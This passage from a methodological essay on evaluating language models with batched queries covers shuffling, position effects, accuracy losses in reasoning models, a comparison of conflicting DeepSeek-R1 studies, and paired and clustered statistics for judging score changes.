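Ordinary language models can be affected more. Gemma4-8B, which wrote its answers in a structured format, changed 36.2% of its yes/no answers when it got both questions at once. These percentages count changes in both directions, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost, if any.

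Delaunay then reversed the order of the two questions on 450 of the texts. Adding the other question changed 13.1% of Clef-Flash-9B's yes/no answers when the yes/no question came second, and 0.9% when it came first. This is what one would expect if later questions can't affect earlier ones. But Nimble-9B changed more of its answers to whichever question came first, so putting the important question first would reduce changes to its answers in Clef-Flash-9B but increase them in Nimble-9B.

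When Delaunay replaced the second question with an unrelated one, "Is the text written in English?", Nimble-9B changed only 0.4% of its multiple-choice answers, compared with 11.1% with the original second question on the same texts. Delaunay concludes that the changes were caused by the relation in meaning between the questions, not by the length of the prompt. This seems plausible, but one very easy question is weak evidence for a general rule. A harder question on an unrelated topic would be a better test.

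If related questions influence each other most, grouping them may be useful when their answers are connected. *SCBO* groups related survey questions. The task is to predict how a particular person would answer new questions, given a description of the person and some of their known answers. For instance, someone's answer about the importance of religion may help predict their view of same-sex marriage.

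The method groups questions by topic and puts the easier ones first, so that the model can use those answers when answering the harder ones. A question counts as easier when it closely resembles one the person has already answered. Compared with one question per prompt, this raised accuracy in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and number of known answers, mostly by two to six points. The average distance between the predicted and actual options fell in all 48.

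In a follow-up on the World Values Survey, the team removed one part of the method at a time. Grouping the questions at random lowered accuracy the most, more than ordering them at random did.

This doesn't prove that the questions themselves inform one another. A batch of eight also combines the known answers that the method would have put in eight separate prompts, so each prediction can draw on up to eight known answers instead of one. Grouping questions at random also makes those shared answers less relevant. A cleaner comparison would give each query asked alone the same eight known answers.

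Both the survey method and the one-class ImageNet batches raise accuracy by putting similar queries together. *SCBO* groups questions by their wording, which anyone can do before knowing the answers, but sorting photographs by class requires the correct labels. A ranger whose camera takes ten pictures in a burst can reasonably put all ten in one prompt, because pictures with such close timestamps probably contain the same animal. An evaluator who groups pictures by their correct labels gives the model information that the ranger wouldn't have.

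### Shuffling and checking

An evaluator should shuffle the queries before dividing them into batches and record the seed, the number from which the software generates its random order. Other people can then rebuild the same batches. It is also worth checking that the shuffle worked. If `N` queries are spread evenly over `K` classes, the chance that two neighbours in the file belong to the same class is

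`(N/K - 1) / (N - 1)`

For 270 photographs of nine species, that is about 11%. In a file sorted by species, 97% of neighbours match.

Counting how often neighbouring answers match can also show whether the model repeats labels even in shuffled batches. The evaluator makes this count for the batched answers and for the model's single-query answers arranged in the same order. If neighbours match much more often in the batched answers, the model is probably carrying labels over from one query to the next. The comparison uses the model's own single-query answers because a model that overuses one label will have many matching neighbours however the queries are packaged.

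The evaluator should then repeat the test with several shuffles. Suppose five shuffles give scores of 70%, 71%, 72%, 73% and 74%, while five runs of a single shuffle all fall within half a point of each other. Most of the variation then comes from the arrangement of the queries, and reporting only the 74% would be misleading. The evaluator should report the average and the range, and use the same five shuffles for every model.

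An evaluator can isolate the effect of position by rotating each batch, as Lin and colleagues did. Kisel and colleagues had about 62 photographs per position, which gives a standard error of about six points at 40% accuracy. Rotating their batches would have put all 625 photographs in each position and reduced the standard error to about two points.

Rotation, however, needs `N/b` prompts for each of `b` rotations. That is `N` prompts in total, as many as the single-query baseline, and each one is longer. Running every batch forwards and backwards needs only two passes and gives every query the same average position. It will catch a steady decline in accuracy from start to finish but may miss a dip in the middle.

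For the duplicate check, the evaluator puts the same question into a batch twice, with different identifiers and several other questions between the two copies. The check should be a separate run so that the extra questions don't affect the reported score. If the model writes its answers, a mismatch is more informative than a match, because the model may copy its first answer.

| Result | Likely explanation |
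|---|---|
| Scores vary more between shuffles than between repeats of one shuffle | The arrangement of queries affects the answers |
| Accuracy falls towards the end of the batch, compared with the same queries asked alone | The model handles later positions worse |
| The two copies of a question get different answers | Each answer depends on what comes before it |
| The two copies agree, but reversing the batch changes their answer | Each answer depends on the whole batch, or the model copied its first answer |
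| Adding questions at the end changes earlier answers | The model reads the whole batch before answering |

The last result is normal in a questions-first batch, but in the alternating layout it would point to a mistake in the evaluator's code.

These checks don't measure whether the answers are right. Feng included a reference program that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability. It passed every independence test and was right 40% of the time. Bespoke-Nimble-9B failed four of the five checks at least once but was among the three most accurate models in the audit, at 89%.

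A software update can also change the outcome. Delaunay found that one small model, Tev1-0.8B, changed many of its yes/no answers when it received two questions together. The effect almost disappeared after an update to Ollama, the program that ran the model. An evaluator should therefore record the server version along with the seed, and rerun the checks after an update.

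## Batching questions for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. When an evaluator batches queries, the model works on all of them in a single trace, `r`. It draws the trace from `p(r | x_1, …, x_b)` and then draws answer `i` from

`p(y_i | x_1, …, x_b, r, y_1, …, y_(i-1))`

A reasoning model writes its whole trace before its first answer, so that answer can depend on work the model wrote for later questions in the batch. This can't happen in an ordinary questions-first batch, where any work for later questions comes after the first answer.

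Questions in a batch also share a token budget, because evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may write, and the reasoning trace counts towards the limit. Under a limit of 32,000 tokens, a single question can use them all, but five questions get at most 6,400 each on average. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which collapsed on batches of 250 or more tweets, are reasoning models, but the batches in this section are much smaller and most of the questions are harder.

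Two 2025 studies tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on batched questions, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics fell by more than half in batches of five, while in the other its average accuracy rose.

### Up to twelve problems per prompt

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks. Five were mathematics tests, ranging from the school problems of GSM8K to the AIME competition papers. The others were GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The largest batches held 12 questions on GSM8K, nine on the medium-difficulty mathematics tests and five on the hardest benchmarks.

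The team built each prompt from `b` consecutive questions, with one prompt starting at each question in the benchmark and the last question wrapping round to the first. Every question therefore appeared once in every position. The design does not balance which questions appear together, because a question always shares its prompt with its neighbours in the file.

DeepSeek-R1 had no trouble with several easy problems at once. It got 96.2% on GSM8K with one problem per prompt and 95.8% with twelve. The harder benchmarks went very differently:

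| Questions per prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 70.2% | 70.5% | 64.5% | 62.9% | 60.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.4% | 50.5% | 44.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 31.3% |

The paper's headline score for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024, 52.5%, is the average of the four batched scores.

Batching also separated models that had looked alike. Two smaller models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, got 93.0% and 94.6% on MATH500 with single questions. Averaged over the batched sizes, they got 66.8% and 89.0%. Some pairs of models even changed places:

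| Benchmark | Model | Alone | Average in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.4% | 42.5% |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.0% | 53.9% |
| MATH500 | AReaL-boba-RL-7B | 95.0% | 60.8% |
| MATH500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| AIME 2024 | o3-mini | 79.2% | 37.8% |
| AIME 2024 | o4-mini | 73.3% | 52.9% |

Only the first pair is a clear reversal. In the other two, batching separated models that were roughly level on single questions. The 7-billion-parameter models were two points apart on single questions, which is ten problems out of 500. With single questions, o3-mini led o4-mini by less than two of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and trailed it on AIME 2025.

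The batched averages for o3-mini and o4-mini in this table are recalculated from the scores at each batch size. For AIME 2024, Pan and colleagues report 34.1% and 49.7%, which match the averages over batches of three, four and five only. Both models did best with two problems per prompt, the size left out. The published average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has the same gap, but DeepSeek-R1's covers all four sizes. DeepSeek-R1 beats o4-mini by 52.5% to 49.7% in the published averages, but o4-mini is very slightly ahead when both are averaged over all four sizes. More sizes are missing on AIME 2025, where the published averages for o3-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash match the two largest sizes alone. o3-mini's published average there is 20.6%, compared with 34.5% over all four sizes.

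Some of the lost accuracy has little to do with mathematics. When the team sorted DeepSeek-R1's errors on AIME 2024, reasoning mistakes and omitted questions were the most common. The model often concentrated on the first problem despite instructions to answer them all. The software that collected the answers also missed some. When a language model collected them instead, the 32-billion-parameter model's batched score on MATH500 rose from 89.0% to 92.2%. That would remove more than half of its apparent loss, assuming that its single-question score wouldn't have risen too. The same change added only about one point on AIME 2024.

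### Fewer tokens and a higher score

In *Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 batches of 5, 10 and 15 queries from 13 benchmarks. With 15 queries per prompt, the models used 76% fewer reasoning tokens per query than with one (710 instead of 2,950). Mean accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

The team's explanation is that batching suppresses overthinking, in which a model keeps rechecking an answer long after finding it. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to join the last letters of five names. It found the right answer early, then spent more than 5,000 tokens on accents and capital letters, until the request timed out with no answer. In a batch with similar questions, it answered correctly. It wrote "wait" 21 times when given five number puzzles separately and once when given them together.

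Telling the models to think less worked worse than batching. On the same kind of puzzle, an instruction to use at most 100 tokens of thinking cut o1's reasoning by only 17%, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 45%. Batches of 15 cut its reasoning by 90% and left its accuracy at 96%.

The reduction in reasoning is convincing, since it appears for both models on every benchmark. The rise in accuracy is much less secure.

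Srivastava and colleagues used 100 queries per benchmark, so at a batch size of 15 each score comes from only seven responses. Their overall mean averages 16 columns, four of which come from one benchmark on extracting events from text. DeepSeek-R1's mean rose by 4.4 points, and 1.6 of those came from SciTab, which tests whether models can check claims against scientific tables. DeepSeek-R1's SciTab score rose from 71% to 97%, while o1's rose from 70% to 71%. Without SciTab, DeepSeek-R1's gain is 2.9 points, and the average gain across both models falls from 3.2 points to 2.6.

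Batching raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 26 points and the other model's by only one, which suggests that something went wrong with DeepSeek-R1's single queries. The team counted timeouts and unreadable answers as wrong, so batching could raise the score just by getting the model to finish. But DeepSeek-R1's single SciTab queries used about 2,200 reasoning tokens on average, fewer than its average across all the benchmarks. If a quarter of them had run until they timed out, the average would probably be higher, unless it leaves out failed requests. Badly formatted answers could also have lowered the single-query score. The number of missing or unreadable answers would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it.

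The MATH500 and BBEH accuracies in the DeepSeek-R1 table also appear to be swapped. The table gives the model 42% on MATH500 and 80% on BBEH, a collection of especially hard reasoning tasks, while o1 has 88% and 42%. Pan and colleagues also measured DeepSeek-R1 at 97.0% on MATH500, which makes 42% hard to believe. The token counts look right, with both models using nearly 10,000 reasoning tokens per query on MATH500 and roughly half that on BBEH. If the two accuracies are swapped, the overall mean stays the same, but the table's MATH500 score is off by almost 40 points.

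### Newer models and pairs of problems

Several reasoning models from late 2025 and 2026 also lose accuracy on hard problems, even when a prompt contains only two. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five of these models on GPQA Diamond and on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad mathematics problems. Each prompt contained two independent problems and an instruction to solve them separately.

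| Model | Olympiad, alone | Olympiad, in pairs | Change in reasoning tokens per olympiad problem | GPQA, alone | GPQA, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 62.4% | −30% | 85.1% | 83.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 52.8% | −39% | 84.1% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −28% | 78.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 67.0% | −41% | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 65.0% | −34% | 81.6% | 70.7% |

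Every model lost at least nine points on the olympiad problems. On GPQA the losses ranged from almost nothing to 14 points.

Accuracy usually fell on both problems in a pair. Qwen3.5-27B got 66.8% of first problems and 58.0% of second problems right, compared with 74.5% when problems were asked alone. gpt-oss-120b lost about ten points in both positions. On LiveCodeBench, though, gpt-oss-120b fell from 89% alone to 51% on first problems but only to 86% on second problems. Because the loss was mostly on the first program, it looks more like a fault in how the model presented its code, or in how the software collected it, than like weaker reasoning.

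Rodionov and colleagues studied which part of the reasoning disappears in a related case, where a single problem follows a long passage of Shakespeare. Qwen3-32B wrote 12% less before its first candidate answer and 36% less afterwards, so most of the missing text was checking. Accuracy fell mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty. Reasoning also gets shorter when problems are batched, but the same explanation may not apply there because the Shakespeare passage isn't a second problem.

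Smaller models that don't reason at length seem less sensitive to extra problems in the prompt that they don't have to solve. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) put several problems in a prompt and asked for the answer to one. On mathematics word problems, accuracy held up fairly well as the number of extra problems grew moderately. Accuracy fell more when the extra problems were on the same topic but needed a different operation.

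A model's accuracy on batched questions also depends on its training. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) further trained JustRL, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on groups of three problems with a shared limit of 5,120 tokens. They rewarded correct answers in the right format but did not directly reward brevity. Before this training, the model scored 85.0% on the AMC 2023 competition with one problem per prompt and 22.5% with five. Afterwards, it scored 87.5% and 50.0%, and it used less than half as many tokens on single problems.

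On MATH500 this training was enough to reverse the order of the two versions:

| Problems per prompt | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| After training on batches | 87.6% | 85.6% | 79.0% |

This comparison is cleaner than those between unrelated models above, because both versions started from the same weights. The version that was worse at single problems was much better at handling five together. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly. It scored lower than the model it came from on single MATH500 problems (88.2% against 93.0%), but higher in batches of nine (66.0% against 49.4%).

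### Can both 2025 studies be right?

The two studies share a model and three benchmarks, so their results can be compared directly at similar batch sizes. The MATH500 figures from Srivastava and colleagues are given here on the assumption that the two columns were swapped.

| DeepSeek-R1 on | Pan and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.2% alone, 95.8% at b = 12 | 98% alone, 96% at b = 15 |
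| MATH500 | 97.0% alone, 88.8% at b = 9 | 80% alone, 86% at b = 10 |
| GPQA | 70.2% alone, 60.7% at b = 5 | 80% alone, 84% at b = 5 |

The results agree on GSM8K. On MATH500, the batched scores are also close, and the results differ mostly in DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on single problems. A single-problem baseline of 80% is very low for a model that scored 97.0% elsewhere. Missing answers, strict matching against the answer key or an unlucky sample could each have lowered it, so the apparent improvement from batching may be due to the low baseline. The results clearly contradict each other only on GPQA.

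Difficulty explains much of the rest. DeepSeek-R1 lost almost nothing on GSM8K but 50 points on AIME 2024. The five newer models fit this pattern less well. Three lost more on the olympiad problems than on GPQA, but gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking lost slightly more on GPQA. Srivastava and colleagues didn't include AIME or any olympiad set, and DeepSeek-R1 started at 96% or higher in five of their 16 columns. They did include problems from India's demanding engineering entrance exam, on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from 88% to 91%. It also kept about three-quarters of its reasoning on those problems, more than on any other benchmark.

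Accuracy on single questions only imperfectly predicts which questions models will answer less accurately in batches. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on precalculus than on pre-algebra when given one problem at a time (98.2% vs. 94.3%), but lower when given nine at once (90.7% vs. 92.5%).

Raising the token limit did little to recover the lost accuracy. When Pan and colleagues reran two models with a limit of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000, accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 16.5% to 16.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 52.5% to 52.8% for the 32-billion-parameter one. They didn't test the higher limit with DeepSeek-R1, but truncated output was rare among its errors. The five newer models had a limit of 80,000 tokens and almost always finished, but they still lost accuracy. Small models can be different. Endless repetition and truncated output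 made up nearly half of Light-R1-7B's errors.

The two teams use overthinking to explain opposite results. Pan and colleagues found that weaker models spend too many tokens on the first question and have too few left for the others. Putting the easy questions first raised accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues found that batching cuts out needless checks. Both can be true if batching makes models check less in general, since checks are wasteful on easy questions but catch mistakes on hard ones. The best example is Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which cut its reasoning by about 40% on both benchmarks when it got problems in pairs, but lost 16 points on the olympiad problems and almost nothing on GPQA.

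Averaging explains very little. An average over four batch sizes hides the steep drop between four and five AIME problems, but DeepSeek-R1 had already lost 15 points with two problems per prompt, and the contradiction on GPQA appears at the same batch size.

That contradiction could have several causes. The four-point gain at a batch size of five is a difference of four questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. The 91% that DeepSeek-R1 reached at a batch size of 15 is harder to dismiss, even though it comes from seven responses. The prompts also differed. Srivastava and colleagues' prompt included a reminder to plan ahead and "answer cheaply and efficiently", which may have shortened the reasoning by itself. They describe their baseline only as standard single-query inference, so it isn't clear whether the single queries included this reminder.

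The teams may have tested different models. Srivastava and colleagues used `deepseek-reasoner` through DeepSeek's online service, and that name doesn't identify a fixed version. A newer version could explain why their single-query score on GPQA was ten points higher.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations. It would test one fixed version of DeepSeek-R1 on all 198 GPQA Diamond questions and on AIME, in batches of 1, 5 and 15, with and without the reminder to be efficient. Token and time limits would be generous enough for every response to finish. The evaluator would record each answer as right, wrong or missing, and repeat the single queries several times to measure how much the baseline varies.

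If the gain on GPQA disappears when the single queries have time to finish, timeouts caused it. If the gain appears only with the reminder, the wording matters more than batching. If GPQA improves without the reminder while AIME gets worse, the explanation based on difficulty and overthinking becomes much stronger.

A further run could test whether shorter reasoning explains the change in accuracy. The evaluator would ask each question alone, stop the model's reasoning at the length it used for that question in a batch, and make the model answer. If accuracy matches the batched score, shorter reasoning is enough to explain the change. If accuracy is still higher than the batched score, the other questions in the batch are interfering in some other way.

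## Finding out why batching changed a score

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt a batch one component at a time to find out why batching had improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's score. Google has since replaced that model, and nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a newer one. Their explanation is less well supported than it first appears, but the approach is good, and its weak points show how to run a better version.

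The team mainly wanted to know whether models improve when a prompt contains hundreds of correctly labelled images. With 810 of these demonstrations in every prompt, classifying one wildlife photograph cost $1.84, or about $500 for all 270. Batches of 50 queries, which shared the demonstrations, reduced the total to about $11. Without demonstrations, batching saved no money, but to the team's surprise it sometimes raised accuracy a lot.

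### Larger batches on ten datasets

The team tried batches of up to 50 queries on ten image datasets. When the prompt included demonstrations, one of the three largest batch sizes did best on eight of the datasets. Single queries did best on the other two, a set of chest X-rays and a set of satellite images called EuroSAT.

Without demonstrations, single queries scored below the best result on most datasets. As with the congressional bill titles, that is weak evidence by itself. But the largest batches scored substantially higher than single queries on three datasets, and on two the score rose consistently as batches grew, which is harder to attribute to luck than one high score. Those two were TerraIncognita, the wildlife photographs, and UCMerced, a test of 420 satellite images showing 21 kinds of land use, such as forests, golf courses and freeways.

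### Rebuilding the batch

Jiang and colleagues suggested three ways the rest of a batch could help. The model could see what images from the dataset look like (domain calibration), it could see images from the different classes (class calibration), and its own earlier answers in the batch could act as demonstrations.

They tested these ideas on TerraIncognita and UCMerced with five kinds of prompt. The last two columns give the change in percentage points compared with asking each query alone.

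| Prompt | What comes with the query | TerraIncognita | UCMerced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| One class | 49 unlabelled images, all of one class | +3.0 | −2.6 |
| Mixed classes | 49 unlabelled images, sampled at random | +6.5 | +4.5 |
| Predicted labels | 49 random images, each with the model's single-query answer | +12.0 | +7.2 |
| Real batch | 49 other queries, which the model also has to answer | Similar to predicted labels | Similar to predicted labels |

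The team treated the change in accuracy from each row of the table to the next as the size of one benefit. On TerraIncognita, domain calibration added 3.0 points, class calibration another 3.5 and self-generated labels another 5.5. On UCMerced, the corresponding changes were −2.6, +7.1 and +2.7 points. Since the self-generated labels brought accuracy close to that of a real batch, the team concluded that the three benefits explain most of the gain.

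The main results table helps to estimate the accuracies behind these changes. It lists Gemini 1.5 Pro's zero-shot accuracy as 59.6% on TerraIncognita and 91.2% on UCMerced. These look like batched scores. Jiang and colleagues say that set of results used batched queries, and if 59.6% were the single-query score, adding predicted labels would have raised it to about 72%, above the 66.7% the model reached with its best number of correctly labelled demonstrations. If the zero-shot scores come from large batches, single-query accuracy was probably around 48% on TerraIncognita and 84% on UCMerced.

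The choice of baseline also changes the paper's main finding. Correctly labelled demonstrations raised accuracy on TerraIncognita by seven points over the zero-shot score in the table. The gain over the zero-shot score from single queries would be about 19 points, though some of that would come from batching.

### Problems with the three-part explanation

The team ran this experiment only on datasets where batching had already helped. If seeing more images and classes is generally useful, it should also help on the datasets where batching made little difference, unless something else cancels the benefit. Running the same five prompts on a few of those datasets would have been a much harder test of the explanation.

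Picking the biggest gains also makes them look larger than they are. If batching had no effect on any of ten datasets and each measured difference had a standard error of four points, the largest measured gain would still average about six points. TerraIncognita's gain of 12 points is well above that, but UCMerced's gain of seven is only slightly above it.

The individual steps are harder to interpret than the total, because each one changes several things at once.

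Adding 49 images of one class shows the model what the dataset looks like, but it may also mislead the model by making it more likely to answer "coyote" after 49 coyotes. Jiang and colleagues don't make clear how they chose the class. If they chose it at random, it would match the query about one time in nine on TerraIncognita and only one time in 21 on UCMerced. The more frequent mismatches might be why accuracy fell by 2.6 points on UCMerced, in which case the fall wouldn't show that domain calibration is useless for satellite images. If the class was always the query's own, the prompt partly revealed the answer.

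Replacing those images with a random sample removes the misleading hint, which may account for some of the 7.1-point gain on UCMerced. The model probably also learns more about the domain, as well as the classes, from a random sample, because photographs of nine species are likely to include more backgrounds, distances and times of day than photographs of one.

Adding the predicted labels also adds other text. The team's demonstrations usually include a question, the full list of classes and an answer with each image. If the team used that format here, the model saw 49 completed examples of how to respond, which could help even if the labels were useless.

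A query in a real batch of 50 also follows an average of only 24.5 answers, rather than 49 predicted labels. Those answers come after all the images, whereas each predicted label comes straight after its own image. If 49 labels add 5.5 points and the benefit grows in proportion to their number, a real batch on TerraIncognita should gain about nine points, not 12.

A simple way to check this is to measure accuracy at each position in the batch. The first answer follows 49 other images but no answers, so accuracy there should be close to that of the mixed-classes prompt. If the model's own answers help, accuracy should then rise towards that of the predicted-labels prompt by the end of the batch. If it stays flat, those answers probably aren't responsible for much of the gain. TerraIncognita has only five or six photographs at each position in a batch of 50, so the evaluator would need to rotate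 the batches to detect a rise this small.

### Did anyone shuffle the queries?

If the photographs were sorted by species, batching could have raised accuracy just because the model repeated its answers, as models did in the one-class ImageNet batches. With 30 photographs of each species, a sorted batch of 50 would contain at most three species.

The prompt code in the paper puts consecutive rows of the test table into each batch. Neither the paper nor the documentation for *ManyICL*, Stanford ML Group's public code for the experiment, mentions shuffling those rows. The documentation shows three sample rows from UCMerced: a forest, a golf course and a freeway. That is a small sign that the files weren't sorted by class, but the public version includes only 42 of the images.

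The predicted-labels prompt gives better evidence because it used a random sample of images and asked for one answer, so the model couldn't exploit a sorted test file. Accuracy was still about as high as with the real batch. A gain of this size therefore doesn't require sorting, although sorting could have contributed to the batched score.

### Counting the answers that changed

Three points on 270 photographs is a net gain of eight. (These counts are approximate. Several of the TerraIncognita changes don't correspond to a whole number of photographs out of 270, though they would all fit a test of 200, so the team may have used a smaller set or averaged several runs.)

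A net gain of eight could come from eight changed answers or from many more. Suppose 20 answers went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The other 238 tell the evaluator nothing about which prompt is better. If the prompts were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to go one way as the other, which gives the test statistic

`z = (20 - 12) / √(20 + 12) ≈ 1.4`

This is McNemar's test, a paired test, meaning that it compares the two results for each query instead of the two totals. By chance alone, 32 changed answers would split at least this unevenly about one time in five. The same net gain can be much stronger or weaker evidence:

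| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.9 |

Jiang and colleagues report the changes in accuracy but not these counts, so a reader can't tell which row is closest to what happened. The full 12-point gain from predicted labels is harder to attribute to chance. If the model got about 130 photographs right when they were queried one at a time, at most 140 could have gone from wrong to right. Even if all 140 did and 108 went from right to wrong, z would be about 2.0.

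Pairing makes a small test much more precise. If two scores near 50% are treated as coming from separate sets of 270 photographs, the standard error of their difference is about 4.3 points. Comparing them photograph by photograph, with 32 changed answers, lowers it to about 2.1 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and finds that pairing the questions and averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison can.

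Even so, 270 photographs are too few to reliably detect a three-point effect. If 12% of answers change, as in the example, an evaluator needs roughly 1,040 queries for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points at the usual 5% significance threshold. That assumes each query is an independent test, which is doubtful when 50 of them share a prompt.

### Fifty answers from one response

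A single error can affect dozens of answers in the same response. The model might misnumber the images, overuse one label or misread the instructions. Fifty answers from one response therefore carry less information than fifty from separate prompts.

The within-batch correlation, `ρ`, measures how much more alike the results are for two queries in the same prompt than for two in different prompts. It is zero if sharing a prompt makes no difference, and one if the queries in each prompt are always all right or all wrong. With batches of equal size, the variance of the overall accuracy grows by a factor of

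`1 + (b - 1) × ρ`

A correlation too small to notice by eye can greatly increase the variance. With `b = 50` and `ρ = 0.05`, the variance is 3.45 times as large as it would be with no correlation. For a model that gets 70% of 500 queries right, this raises the standard error from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points.

| Within-batch correlation | Variance multiplied by | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent queries |
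|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0 points | 500 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 2.5 points | 336 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 3.8 points | 145 |
| 0.20 | 10.8 | 6.7 points | 46 |

TerraIncognita's 270 photographs fill only six prompts of up to 50. At a correlation of 0.05, the standard error of the 59.6% batched score would be about 5.5 points. The underlying accuracies with a real batch and with the predicted labels, described as "similar", could therefore easily differ by as much as the 5.5 points that the team attributed to the labels.

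Jiang and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results to see how much the score varies. They don't say whether they resampled individual images or whole prompts. Resampling individual images would ignore the correlation between answers in the same prompt and make the error bars on the batched scores too small.

The same problem occurs when an evaluator asks a model each question several times. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, cites cases in which standard errors that account for such clusters are more than three times as large as the usual standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests several paraphrases of each question, so it resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. When queries are batched, all the queries in one prompt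 form a cluster.

An evaluator can account for this without estimating `ρ`. The evaluator scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, then subtracts each query's single-query score from its batched score. A prompt's gain is the average of these differences over its queries. The standard error of the overall gain is the standard deviation of the prompt gains divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

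For example, ten prompts of 50 queries might show these gains, in points:

`+6, +4, -2, +8, +2, +4, -4, +6, +2, +4`

The average is +3.0 and the standard deviation is about 3.7, so the standard error is about 1.2 points. With only ten prompts, a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from about +0.4 to +5.6. Five hundred queries are enough to suggest a gain, but too few to estimate its size precisely.

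This method treats each prompt as one observation, so adding prompts helps more than making them longer. Splitting 500 queries into 50 batches of 10 gives a much better idea of how results vary between prompts than splitting them into 10 batches of 50. But it also tests a different batch size, so an evaluator who wants to know about batches of 50 needs more queries, or several shuffles of the same ones.

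### Changing one thing at a time

Jiang and colleagues added components in only one order, and a different order could have given different results. A crossed design avoids this problem by testing every combination of two or more choices. Here, the choices are whether the extra photographs come from the dataset or are unrelated to it, and whether predicted labels accompany them.

The unrelated photographs control for length, so they should match the photographs in the other prompts in number and in tokens per photograph. The evaluator can also keep the text the same by pairing them with the labels predicted for the dataset photographs, in the same order. A model that benefits only from seeing the class names, or how often each one occurs, should then benefit equally with either set of photographs.

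The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Extra photographs | Without labels | With predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the dataset | 47% | 49% |
| From the dataset | 54% | 61% |

If the evaluator adds the dataset photographs first and the labels second, each seems to raise the score by seven points. In the opposite order, the labels seem to add two points and the photographs 12. Both orders are valid. The labels add two points with unrelated photographs and seven with photographs from the dataset, so part of the gain comes from combining the labels with the dataset photographs. The evaluator can't detect this by adding the changes in only one order.

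Suppose the model also scores 50% when it sees each query alone. Then the extra length lowers the score by three points, and the content of the dataset photographs raises it by seven. Without the control, an evaluator would see only the net gain of four points. Separating the two effects matters because an evaluator might get most of the benefit from ten photographs instead of 49, with a shorter prompt.

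Two further prompts would make the effect of the labels easier to interpret. One shows each photograph with its question and a meaningless placeholder in place of the answer, which tests whether the extra text and format are enough to change the score. The other shuffles the predicted labels among the photographs, which keeps the mix of classes but breaks the link between each photograph and its label.

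The design still needs to connect these prompts to a real batch, in which the model writes the other answers itself. For a model that doesn't reason first, the evaluator can put 50 questions in a prompt and score only the last one, in three versions:

```
Answer question 50 only.
Answer question 50 first, then questions 1 to 49.
Answer questions 1 to 49, then question 50.
```

All three versions contain the same photographs in the same places. If the first two give different scores, asking for more work affects the answer even before the model has done any of it. If the last two differ, the 49 earlier answers are the likely cause, though the wording of the instruction also changes slightly. Unlike the predicted-labels prompt, this comparison uses answers the model wrote in the batch.

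A particularly clear or confusing set of extra photographs could also raise or lower the whole score. An evaluator who puts the same 49 photographs before every query has tested only one set, however many queries there are. It is better to draw several sets, use each one with every query in every condition, and report how much the results vary between sets. The query itself must never appear among the extra photographs.

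Such a test is affordable but costs far more than ordinary batching. At the prices Jiang and colleagues paid, a prompt with 50 image questions cost about 19 cents. Asking about 270 photographs in separate prompts, each with 49 other photographs, would cost roughly $50 per condition for each set of extra photographs, compared with about $1 for the single-query baseline.

### Checks on the experiment itself

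*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts Kaplan's method for testing whether techniques that speed up models change the quality of their output. Kaplan's method included three safeguards that would also help here.

One check is a null test, in which the evaluator runs the same condition twice and compares the results as if they came from different conditions. Any large difference must come from noise or a mistake in the analysis. For a batching experiment, the second run should use a new shuffle.

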